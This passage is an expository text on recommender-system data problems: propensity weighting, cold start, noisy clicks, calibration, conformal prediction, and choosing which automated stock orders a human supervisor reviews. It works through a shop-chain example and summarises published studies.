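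Inverse propensity weighting divides 1 by the probability that a rating was recorded and uses the result as that rating's weight, so recorded ratings also represent similar ones that are missing. Fives were recorded with probability 0.8, so each counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. Ones were recorded with probability 0.2, so each counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. The 40 recorded fives and the 10 recorded ones then represent 50 people each, which restores the mean of 3.0.

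Weighting works badly when some propensities are very small. If people who disliked the film rated it with probability 0.02, one rating would have to stand for 50 people, and there would be a 36% chance that none of the 50 rated it. Developers often set a minimum propensity, which makes the estimate steadier but reintroduces some bias. When a propensity is zero, weighting fails altogether. For example, a shop that stocks 12 sandwiches a day never records selling 20 in a day, so there is no such day to give more weight.

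Doubly robust estimation starts from the guesses and uses the weighted records to correct them. It gives the right answer on average if either the guesses or the propensities are right. The film example shows both cases.

| Guesses | Propensities | Estimated mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong (4.2 for everyone) | Right (0.8 and 0.2) | 3.0 |
| Right for every viewer | Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | 3.0 |
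| Wrong (4.2 for everyone) | Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | 4.2 |

Doubly robust estimation is therefore useful when one of its two models is wrong, but developers often fit both to the same biased records, so both may well be wrong together.

### Where propensities come from

Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of estimating propensities. One asks a small random sample of users for ratings and then applies Bayes' rule:

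$$P(\text{rated}\mid 5) = \frac{P(5\mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(5)} = \frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.8$$

The service can count the first two quantities in its records, but P(5), the share of all viewers who would give a 5, has to come from the random sample. The other method uses recorded features, such as age and location, to predict who rates what. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that nothing else affects both a person's opinion of an item and their chance of rating it.

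To test propensity weighting, Schnabel and colleagues used a model to complete a table of film ratings, adjusted it to look realistic, and then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones. They compared two sets of predictions. One predicted 5 stars for some 1-star ratings and had a true average error of 0.102 stars, while the other predicted 5 stars for some 4-star ratings and had a true average error of 0.026. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. Propensity weighting recovered both true values.

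Weighting also helped with real data. On song ratings, it cut the mean squared error for randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On ratings of coats by 290 online workers, it cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093. The researchers estimated the song propensities from a random sample and the coat propensities from recorded features. This may explain part of the difference, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

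Nearly a decade later, propensities were still the weak point. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that developers commonly derive them from an item's popularity with a simple formula, and calls setting them well a major challenge. Hidden causes are another difficulty. If friends recommend a film to people they expect to like it, the recommendation affects both who watches and what they think, but the service has no record of it. One response, described in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025), is to assume that each true propensity lies within some range of its estimate and train for the worst case in that range, though someone must still judge how wide the range should be.

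Randomly collected data would be more conclusive, but they are expensive. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small random sample to correct propensity and imputation models trained on the large biased set. This seems like a sensible use of a limited budget, because a few hundred random ratings are too few to train a recommender but can be enough to show that an estimate of 4.2 should be 3.0.

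### New users and new items

A new product has no sales history at all, a problem known as cold start. The usual remedy is to borrow from similar products. Suppose the chain introduces a mango yoghurt, similar yoghurts sell 12 a day, and the new one averages 20 over its first three days. If the chain gives the similar products the weight of seven days, its estimate is

$$\frac{3\times 20 + 7\times 12}{3+7} = 14.4$$

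After thirty days at 20, the estimate would be 18.5. The weight of seven reflects how closely developers expect the new yoghurt to resemble the others. For a new shop, the chain can use data from shops of similar size and location. For a new user, a film service can start with popular films or ask for a few ratings.

The few early records of a new item may also be unusually misleading. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, studied Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service that receives tens of millions of new videos a day. They found 37.7% more new videos in the top tenth of clickbait scores than in the bottom tenth. New videos also appeared more often near the end of a list, where viewers can easily miss them. So people may watch a new video only because its cover is enticing, or not watch it because they never noticed it.

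Their remedy is to adjust each recorded label, 1 for a view and 0 for none, towards a prediction from similar established videos:

1. Software finds the established videos whose pictures, sound and text most resemble the new one. The offline experiments used five.
2. The model predicts how likely this user is to watch each of them, and averages the predictions with more weight on closer matches. Call the result $y^p$.
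3. It computes an uncertainty t, below 1, which is high when the new video has few views and the recorded label $\tilde y$ disagrees with the model's own prediction.
4. It trains on the corrected label $w y^p + (1-w)\tilde y$, where $w = t/(1+t)$.

If someone scrolls past a new cooking video but has an 80% predicted chance of watching similar ones, then with t = 0.5 the label rises from 0 to about 0.27. The recorded label always keeps more than half the weight, which limits the error when the person noticed the video and disliked it. A dull cooking video still ends up with a label that is somewhat too high when similar videos are good.

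In a five-day live test in January 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the method raised watch time for new videos by 2.9% and cut very short views by 2.0%. Recommending videos with little viewing history, known as the cold-start problem, remains hard. For the least-watched videos in a TikTok dataset, one model's top twenty recommendations included 0.1% of the videos users had watched. The method raised this share to 0.5%, compared with 12.7% for better-known videos.

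### Inputs missing at the moment of recommending

Today's inputs can also be incomplete. At 16:00 the weather feed may be down, or a shop may not have sent its stock count. The system must still propose orders, because they go out at 18:00 whether or not the data arrive.

The worst way to handle a missing value is to let software treat it as zero. If the forecast is 40 sandwiches and 15 remain on the shelf, the right order is 25. If the stock count is missing and the system treats it as zero, it orders 40, which doesn't look obviously wrong.

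Using the last known count is better if it is recent. The system can also update that count by subtracting sales and adding deliveries since then, or use a second model trained without the missing input. It helps to give the recommendation as a range when the count is uncertain. If the shelf probably holds between 5 and 25 sandwiches, the right order is between 15 and 35, and the manager can phone the shop if the difference matters.

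Another common method gives the model an extra input that marks whether a value is missing. This can improve forecasts, because gaps are often informative. If staff skip the stock count when the shop is busy, a missing count is a sign of high demand. But if a software fault later blocks counts from quiet shops too, the model will order too much for those shops, because the reason for the gaps has changed while demand has not.

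Developers may not notice any of this in testing. Historical files often contain values that arrived late, such as stock counts corrected the next day, so a model can do well on those files but badly with the data available at 16:00. A fairer test leaves out any data that was not yet available at the time of each recommendation.

### Four sources of noise

Some noise comes from users who rate inconsistently without intending to mislead. Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues (2021), in *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, review work on this and cite an experiment by Amatriain and colleagues in which 40% of users gave ratings inconsistent with their earlier ones. If people rate too high about as often as too low, averaging many ratings removes most of the error.

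Mistaken clicks mostly bias the records in one direction, so collecting more of them doesn't make the records more accurate. A person can easily open a video by accident or because of a misleading title, and the click then counts in the video's favour.

Sensor error can be random or constant. A shelf scale's readings may vary by a carton or two around the correct count, or they may be four cartons too high all month. Averaging the readings reduces the random error but not the constant one, which someone has to find by counting the cartons.

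Manipulation is noise that someone creates on purpose. Sellers may post fake reviews, and a shop manager who fears running out may report less stock than the shop has. A service can limit the influence of any one account and look for groups of accounts that give the same ratings within an hour. However, manipulators can change their methods once a filter starts to catch them, so an error rate measured last month may no longer apply.

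### What a click is worth

A noise transition matrix gives the chance of each recorded value for each true value. Suppose it looks like this for a video service:

| | Click | No click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User would like the video | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| User would not like it | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If users click on 24% of the videos they see and π is the share they would like, then

$$0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$$

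so π = 0.2. Out of 100 videos, the user would like 20 and clicks on 16 of those, and also clicks on 8 of the 80 they would not like. A click therefore signals liking 16 times in 24, or two times in three. Of the 76 videos without a click, the user would have liked four.

The matrix corrects the totals but doesn't show which 8 of the 24 clicks were mistaken. The results are also sensitive to the error rates. If users click on 15% of the videos they wouldn't like, instead of 10%, the same click rate implies that they like only 14% of videos and that fewer than half of their clicks are on videos they like.

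Service operators can estimate the error rates by asking a random sample of users whether they liked what they clicked on and what they passed over. Without a survey, they need an assumption, such as the one Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, that at least one user is certain to like some item and at least one is certain not to like one. The highest click probability in the data is then 0.8 and the lowest is 0.1, which gives both error rates.

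I would trust a survey more than this method, because it relies on a model's most extreme predictions.

It also assumes the same error rates for every video, but the Kuaishou figures suggest that new videos attract more misleading clicks than established ones.

### Removing suspect clicks

Many denoising methods try to pick out individual mistaken clicks. Most use the loss, a measure of how badly the model's prediction fits a record. If the model gave a recorded click a 1% chance, the loss is high, and the method gives the click less weight or deletes it.

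However, a high loss can also mean that the model has too little data on the item. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, proved that if genuine clicks on rare items tend to have higher losses than clicks on popular ones, giving less weight to high-loss clicks shifts the training data further towards popular items. Rare items then become even harder to predict.

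Their correction weakens denoising for rare items. If the ordinary method gives a click weight v, theirs gives it

$$(1-s) + s\,v$$

where s is the square root of the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. A click that the model gave a 1% chance has v = 0.40 at their usual setting. It keeps that weight if it is on the most popular item, but gets 0.94 if the item is only 1% as popular.

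They tested the method against six others on film, book and business reviews, treating low ratings as mistaken clicks. The table gives the percentage of each user's held-out items that appeared in the top fifty recommendations, for two of the three models they used. GMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and LightGCN also draws on chains of users and items linked by clicks.

| Model and data | No denoising | Best of the six other methods | Zeng and colleagues' method |
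| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMF, films | 20.0 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| GMF, books | 12.2 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| GMF, businesses | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| LightGCN, films | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| LightGCN, books | 17.7 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| LightGCN, businesses | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 |

On the book and business data, LightGCN without any denoising beat every other combination in the table, so changing the model helped more than cleaning the clicks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out noise by combining evidence from many linked users. The small differences may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs. In the film test, every rating below 5 also counted as a mistaken click, which is too strict for a rating of 4.

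Click records are hard to denoise because nobody has reliable labels for which real clicks were mistakes. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses simulated users to generate clicks whose errors are known, and trains a denoising model on them. This solves the labelling problem only to the extent that simulated users make the same mistakes as real ones.

### Filtering sensor readings

Sensors produce a stream of readings, so software can compare each one with its neighbours. A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value of the last few readings. If a cold-room thermometer reads 4.1, 4.0, 19.7, 4.2 and 4.1 degrees, the mean is 7.2 but the median is 4.1, so the spike has no effect.

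A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a measurement according to how uncertain each is. Suppose the chain calculates from sales and deliveries that a shelf holds 20 cartons, with a variance of 4, while the shelf scale indicates 26, with a variance of 16. The filter gives the measurement a weight of

$$K = \frac{4}{4+16} = 0.2$$

and estimates 20 + 0.2 × (26 − 20) = 21.2 cartons. The variance of the new estimate is 3.2, lower than that of either source. At the next reading, the filter updates the prediction for sales since then and repeats the calculation.

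Filters delay the response to real changes, just as long averaging windows do. If the cold room breaks down and the temperature jumps to 12 degrees, a median of five readings stays near 4 until the third high reading. Filters also don't correct a stuck sensor, since its constant reading is already smooth. A separate check can raise an alarm when a reading hasn't changed for hours, or when the scale and the sales records keep differing in the same direction.

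### When data are both missing and noisy

Correcting for gaps alone can leave a large error if the recorded values are also wrong. Li and colleagues combined the two corrections. They first replace the ordinary loss for each record with one that allows for the error rates. Write $\ell_1$ for the loss if the user truly likes the item and $\ell_0$ for the loss if not. With the error rates above, the corrected losses are

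$$\text{click: } \frac{0.9\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0}{0.7} \qquad \text{no click: } \frac{0.8\,\ell_0 - 0.1\,\ell_1}{0.7}$$

The corrected losses average out to exactly $\ell_1$ for a liked item, which gets a click 80% of the time, and to $\ell_0$ for an item the user doesn't like. The method then uses them in place of $y_j$ in the imputation, propensity or doubly robust formula.

In a simulation based on film ratings, the researchers hid some ratings, flipped others at these error rates, and used each method to estimate how inaccurate six flawed sets of predictions were. The table shows how far off those estimates were on average, relative to the true inaccuracy.

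| Correction | Average mistake |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21% |
| Imputation only | 43% |
| Propensity weighting only | 18% |
| Doubly robust only | 15% |
| Noise only | 15% |
| Doubly robust and noise, with estimated error rates | 8% |
| Doubly robust and noise, with the true error rates | 2% |

Imputation alone was worse than no correction, presumably because the imputed values were inaccurate. The gap between 8% and 2% comes from not knowing the error rates, and it is a reason to pay for a survey.

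Gains on real datasets were smaller. Li and colleagues measured the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. On the song ratings, plain matrix factorisation scored 0.632, propensity weighting 0.648, the best existing method 0.662, and the combined doubly robust method 0.671. On a short-video dataset, the combined doubly robust method scored 0.662, slightly below the best existing method's 0.665, but combining the noise correction with propensity weighting scored 0.671. More accurate averages evidently don't always improve a ranking much.

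### How noise limits measurable accuracy

Noise in the test data makes even a perfect system look imperfect. If recorded ratings equal true opinions plus independent random error with variance σ², then

$$\text{measured squared error} = \text{true squared error} + \sigma^2$$

If the noise in users' ratings has a standard deviation σ of 0.6 stars, a perfect model has a measured error of 0.60. A model whose true error is 0.30 has a measured error of √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.67, so eliminating its true error would lower its measured error by only 0.07. Researchers can estimate σ by asking people to rate the same films twice, since the difference between the two ratings has variance 2σ².

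This is the "magic barrier" mentioned earlier. Al Jurdi and colleagues trace the term to Herlocker and colleagues, who noticed that many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 stars on film ratings, and that older ones did about as well when carefully tuned. Al Jurdi and colleagues argue that later researchers misunderstood this work and tried to calculate the barrier more precisely, when Herlocker and colleagues had wanted different measures of success. They also suggest comparing any method that deletes noisy ratings with deleting ratings at random, which is a useful check.

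Clicks limit measured accuracy in a similar way. In the video example, a model that predicted exactly what each user liked would fail to match the clicks on 4 liked videos and 8 disliked ones out of 100, so its measured accuracy would be 88%. A model that scored higher would have learned to predict some of the errors in the click data, perhaps by recognising misleading covers, and might be worse at predicting what people enjoy.

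The shop chain's reliability figure depends on its records in the same way. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 orders are wrong, and the later sales and waste records misclassify 2% of all orders. The records would mark 196 of the wrong orders as wrong, but also 196 correct orders. Measured reliability would be about 96% instead of 98%, and half of the apparent errors the manager investigated would be correct orders.

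## Choosing what the supervisor sees

At two minutes an order, the shop manager can check only 60 of the 10,000 orders, so software has to choose which ones. Suppose 100 orders are wrong this evening, instead of the usual 200. The obvious way to start looking for them is to use the system's own estimate of how likely each order is to be right.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Such an estimate is useful as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a classification model as calibrated if, among all cases in which it gives a label probability b, the label is correct in a share b. If the system gives each of 2,000 orders a 95% chance of being right, about 1,900 should be right.

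Neural networks often fail this test. Many end with a softmax step, which rescales the network's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, but nothing in that step makes the numbers match real frequencies. Developers can compare the scores with outcomes on data they kept out of training, and adjust them. For the shop chain, the comparison might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Orders | Wrong orders | Share right |
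| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.8% | 8,000 | 16 | 99.8% |
| 98% | 1,800 | 36 | 98% |
| 90% | 200 | 48 | 76% |

Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct recommendations across groups, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is only 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 percentage points, even though stated confidence is 14 points too high in the group that most needs checking.

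Good calibration isn't enough for choosing orders either. A system that gave every order a 99% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated for this evening but wouldn't help the manager choose. The scores in the table are less well calibrated but much better for selection, because 60 orders from the bottom group would include about 14 wrong ones.

People can also learn to correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system had correctly identified the more numerous colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equal in number, so participants had only the system's stated confidence to go on. After each of 50 trials, they were told whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about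 the same final level as with an unbiased score. When high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers model a person's belief v that the system is right, given its stated confidence c, as

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. Participants started with b around 0.6, so they read a stated 50% as about 65%. After each trial, the model shifts b and w in proportion to how far v was from the outcome.

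The shop manager has much less to learn from, because her system is wrong once in a hundred orders and some outcomes take a month to arrive. In the experiment, the system was wrong half the time and feedback was immediate. If demand drifts, the relationship she is learning also changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For example, the chain could ask for a range that contains the actual daily demand for sandwiches nine times in ten.

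1. Developers set aside 99 recent days that they did not use to train the model.
2. For each day, they work out how far the forecast was from actual demand.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 8 sandwiches.
4. They put that margin around each new forecast, so a forecast of 40 becomes a range of 32 to 48.

In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest error. For classification, the error can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, and the set then includes every label whose error would be no larger than the cut-off. Either way, the guarantee is

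$$\Pr\left(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The method requires the calibration days and the new day to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The model doesn't have to be good, because a bad one just produces wider ranges. But the chain needs to know true demand on the calibration days, which the tills don't record when a shelf empties.

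*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible datasets and new cases. If a football match takes place near the shop on one day in ten, the ranges could be right on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of match days and still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these ranges as "personalized". Developers can aim for the target coverage within chosen groups, such as match days, but that takes more data.

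In screening for retinal disease, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, for some models, prediction sets built from raw scores contained the right answer in 0% to 37% of cases. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target but did not guarantee a reliable prediction for any individual patient.

The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but coverage with one particular set can be well above or below 90%, especially when the set is small. The typical deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration days, 3 with 99 and 1 with 999. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may use calibration sets that are too small because of the guarantee.

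Drift breaks the guarantee because days before and after the change are no longer exchangeable. The range is still based on errors from before the change, so it stays as narrow as it was, like the system's other confidence estimates.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by changing the allowed miss rate after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

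Here err is 1 if the last range missed and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005. They proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. They tested the method on daily stock volatility. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed ranges failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the success rate of adaptive ranges stayed near 90%. They chose the four stocks in their main chart because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all twelve they examined.

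With these settings, the long-run guarantee allows a gap of up to 181/T after T forecasts, which is still ten percentage points after five years of daily forecasts. If demand suddenly moves further from the forecast than any calibration error, the method may miss 23 times in a row before the range is wide enough. A step size of 0.05 would cut this to three, but the ranges would then swing between very narrow and very wide. The method can also adjust only after each outcome is recorded, so it reacts late for products such as cheese.

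People make better decisions with these sets than with a fixed number of suggestions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave participants either no help, the model's top three answers or a conformal set with the same coverage. The tasks were to recognise objects, emotions in online comments, and types of name in a sentence. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three on all three tasks, for example 59.1% against 55.4% on emotions. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. However, the model's first choice was more accurate than the assisted people on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it was right 67.2% of the time.

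A set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who form their own answer and check whether it is in the set, and others who use the set to narrow their search. They show that, without further information, no single way to use a set is best. For stock orders, the set's width may be most useful for selecting which orders to review, since the manager can skip a wide range if the same order would be reasonable at both ends.

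### Flags, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose the chain builds a flagger, software that marks suspicious orders using confidence scores, range widths and anything else that helps. It catches 80% of wrong orders and also flags 5% of right ones. Of the 10,000 orders, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right, so it raises

$$0.80\times 100 + 0.05\times 9{,}900 = 80 + 495 = 575 \text{ flags}$$

Only 14% of the flagged orders are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because there are 99 right orders for every wrong one. Checking all the flags at two minutes each takes 19 hours, which would require ten managers, since each has two hours. If a manager recognises half of the wrong orders she sees, the process stops 40 of the 100 errors.

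The chain can move the threshold, the score above which the flagger marks an order. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong orders follow two bell curves of equal width, and that somebody reads every flag.

| Right orders flagged | Wrong orders flagged | Total flags | Share true | Hours | Errors stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 35% | 55 | 64% | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1% | 56% | 155 | 36% | 5.2 | 28 |
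| 5% | 80% | 575 | 14% | 19 | 40 |
| 10% | 89% | 1,079 | 8% | 36 | 44 |
| 20% | 95% | 2,075 | 5% | 69 | 48 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% adds 17 hours of work and stops about four more errors. With only one manager, a looser threshold can reduce the number of errors stopped. If she reads 60 of the 575 flags in no particular order, she sees about eight errors and stops four. The strictest threshold produces only 55 flags, so she can read them all and stop 17 errors, even though the flagger misses 65 of the 100.

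Sorting the flags by score would achieve nearly the same without a strict threshold, because she could start at the top and stop at 18:00. Sorting by expected loss is better still. An order with a 30% chance of wasting £20 has an expected loss of £6, while one with a 2% chance of wasting £2,000 has an expected loss of £40 and should come first.

False alarms also make her less likely to act on the true flags she does read. Suppose half of the wrong orders and a tenth of the right ones are well above last week's order. Among the 575 flags, about 40 wrong orders and 50 right ones show this jump, so an order that shows it is still more likely to be right than wrong, and she could reasonably leave it alone. Among the 55 flags from the strictest threshold, about 17 wrong orders and two right ones show it, so the same jump should make her strongly suspect the order.

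If most flags prove false, her baseline trust in flags falls, as in Li and Steyvers' model, and she may spend one minute on each instead of two. If she then recognises only 30% of the wrong orders, she stops 24 errors instead of 40 across all 575 flags. Labelling some flags "urgent" probably won't help for long. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on stated confidence.

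Grouping similar flags, such as those for the Friday lunch orders, reduces the supervisor's load without hiding anything. Flags also need to arrive early enough for the supervisor to act, and one at 17:58 is almost useless. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Marot and colleagues to alert electricity grid operators in advance when the system has low confidence in its actions, so that they can get involved before an emergency.

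### Withholding recommendations and learning to defer

A flagged order still goes out if nobody acts. For very doubtful cases, the system can instead abstain (withhold its recommendation). The chain then has to decide what happens at 18:00. It can use a simple rule that repeats last week's order, which keeps the manager on the loop. Or it can hold the order until she approves it, which puts her in the loop for that order and may leave the shelf empty when she is away.

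Whether abstaining helps depends on what people would do without the recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, write the average benefit of a system with strictness θ as

$$\bar U(\theta) = p(\theta)\,\mu(\theta) + (1-p(\theta))\,\bar U^{\text{org}}$$

where p is the chance that some recommendation passes the filter, μ is the average benefit of those that pass, and the last term is the average benefit when people choose for themselves. A stricter filter usually raises μ but lowers p. Under their assumptions, there is a single best strictness somewhere between recommending everything and recommending nothing.

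A simulation of 250 travellers choosing leisure trips over 60 days tested two recommendation filters. One required a high enough probability that the trip's enjoyment would outweigh its travel cost. The other required the expected regret, compared with the traveller's best alternative, to be low enough. If a better candidate passed the filter, the system recommended it instead of abstaining.

| Policy | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Recommendations withheld |
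| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| At least 60% chance of a net benefit | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Low expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

The two filters closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of preferences. The regret filter cut the share of travellers who did worse than they would have alone from 39.7% to 31.3%. The first filter's results peaked at two required probabilities, 30% and 60%, although the theory predicts one peak. Random variation may explain this, since each figure averages only five runs. A more important limitation is that the travellers were synthetic, and their tastes followed the same kind of formula that the filters used to judge trips.

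If a system decides when to abstain using only its own confidence, it can pass people the cases that they also find hard. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people without help were less accurate on the examples for which the model produced larger sets. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier study in which, for this reason, showing confidence did not improve decisions.

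Learning to defer addresses the problem by estimating the person's errors as well as the system's. Deferral means passing a case to a person because the person is likely to do better. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if it decides for itself. Training then tries to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(1-r_i)\,\ell(f_i,y_i) + r_i\left(\ell(h_i,y_i)+c\right)\right]$$

where $f_i$ is the system's decision, $h_i$ the person's, $y_i$ the right answer, ℓ the cost of an error and c the cost of the person's time. The best policy defers a case when the system's expected error cost is greater than the person's plus c.

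Suppose the system has a 40% chance of getting each of two orders wrong. One is for sandwiches at a shop beside a closed office. The manager can phone the shop, and she would be wrong only 10% of the time. The other is for a new energy drink that nobody knows how to forecast, and she would be wrong 45% of the time. A confidence threshold treats the two orders alike, but learning to defer sends her only the sandwich order. If too many orders still reach her, developers can raise c until she gets about 60 an evening.

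Her errors are difficult to estimate. If the chain records her judgment only on orders that the flagger chose, it has no evidence on how she would handle the rest, so it needs her to judge some random orders too. Her accuracy can also change as she gains experience or as the shops change, so a policy trained on her decisions from last year may be wrong this year.

### What to show with a flagged order

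Once an order reaches the manager, a confidence score alone may have little effect on her decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system expressed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, found that the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, though the quality of its explanations changed this considerably.

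Experts can be misled too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so in those cases the display itself was misleading.

High confidence can also make people disagree more with a system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants departed further from an AI system's judgment that someone was lying when the system was more confident. With the more accurate system, the average departure rose from 8 points for an indecisive judgment to 26 for a very confident one. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because an extreme judgment leaves more room to disagree in one direction.

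People's preferences are weak evidence of what helps them. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses who reviewed a home-monitoring system rated conformal ranges as clear and useful and disliked uncalibrated ranges. Those ratings did not measure whether the nurses made better decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small test of scheduling software, people were more confident in their decisions when the display omitted uncertainty. If they were overconfident, that could be a reason to show the uncertainty.

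A single score also combines kinds of doubt that call for different responses. If the system is unsure because sandwich sales vary from day to day, the manager can do nothing about it before 18:00. If it is unsure because a stock count is missing, she can phone the shop. A useful screen for a flagged order might therefore include:

- the proposed order of 25 sandwiches, with a demand forecast of 40 and a range of 32 to 48
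- the shelf count of 15, with a warning that it is two days old and that today's is missing
- the time of the weather forecast and the date of the last training data
- what would happen with other orders, such as more waste but a smaller risk of running out at 35

The age of each input matters because a forecast doesn't show whether its data are old. The screen should compare each age with what is normal for that input, since two days is too old for a shelf count but not for a product description.

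Showing the supervisor several alternatives can keep the decision from becoming a choice between accepting and rejecting one recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It gives operators evidence for and against several possible actions, which leaves more of the weighing to their expertise. A supervisor with 60 orders to review in two hours would not have time for a full comparison of each, so the chain might reserve it for the few most expensive orders.

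### Context or explanations

An explanation describes how a system reached its recommendation, for instance by listing the inputs that influenced it most. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) argues that explanations come too late. It divides a decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A typical recommender does the first two and proposes a decision, while the person serves as a safety check at the end. They have to judge the recommendation without having formed any picture of the situation, and an explanation only helps them work backwards from the answer. The paper proposes showing people the situation first.

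They tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants used charts of a probe's planned path to decide whether to land it, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their decision. All groups recorded their own decision first, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Some were also given context at the start: satellite positions, weather and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. When the system was right only 60% of the time, context significantly reduced agreement with its wrong advice, but only towards 40%, and ideally it would have been zero.

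*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared context with explanations, using data from 180 people and the same 60% accurate system. The explanation was a sentence naming the charts behind the advice, such as one in which heating looked risky, and it supported the advice even when the advice was wrong. People made the right final decision about 70% of the time with neither aid and about 80% with context, explanations or both. Those who saw only explanations changed their decisions to match the system slightly more often than those who saw context.

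This is moderate evidence for context. The data for the groups with no aid and with context alone came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people among all four groups. The reported p-value for changing decisions (below 0.0001) also doesn't match the reported F statistic, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

The design also favoured context because the system failed in particular weather conditions and the context included the weather. Participants could therefore see what caused the errors. Context would help the shop manager as much only if it showed what caused the system's errors, such as the closure of an office.

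Explanations seem to help least on hard cases, where people need them most. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with AI advice. Highlighting the words that influenced the system made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy cases. This benefit shrank as cases got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights tended to make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Someone who already has some idea of the answer can notice that the highlighted words don't support the advice, but someone with no idea has little else to judge it by.

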